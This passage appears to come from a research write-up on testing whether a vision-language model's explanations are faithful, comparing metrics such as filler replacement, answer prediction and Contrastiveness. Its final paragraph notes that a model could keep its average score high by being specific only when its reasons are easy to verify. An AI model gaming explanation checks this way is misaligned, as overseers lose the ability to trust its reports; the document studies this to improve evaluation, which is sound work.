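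| Replacing the reasoning with filler | Probably low | Possibly high, as the text gives the answer away | Possibly high, as the text supports the answer |
| Predicting the same answer | Little or no gain | Largest possible gain | Large gain |
| Predicting answers to new photos | Little or no gain | No gain, as the observer already has the answer | Little gain, or a loss if it misleads the observer |

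The filler row assumes that the model writes its explanation before its answer. The cue row assumes that the changed answer comes with an explanation that has the same fault.

The faithful explanation, "There is a cup in the photo", would score 0 on word match and about 0.5 on Contrastiveness, no better than the vague one. It would do well if the tester removed the cup or asked an observer to predict answers about new photos.

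Vague explanations often contain nothing that a measure can test. If researchers leave them out, a model can keep its average score high by being specific only when its reasons are easy to verify. Researchers should therefore publish the share of explanations they could not score along with the average.
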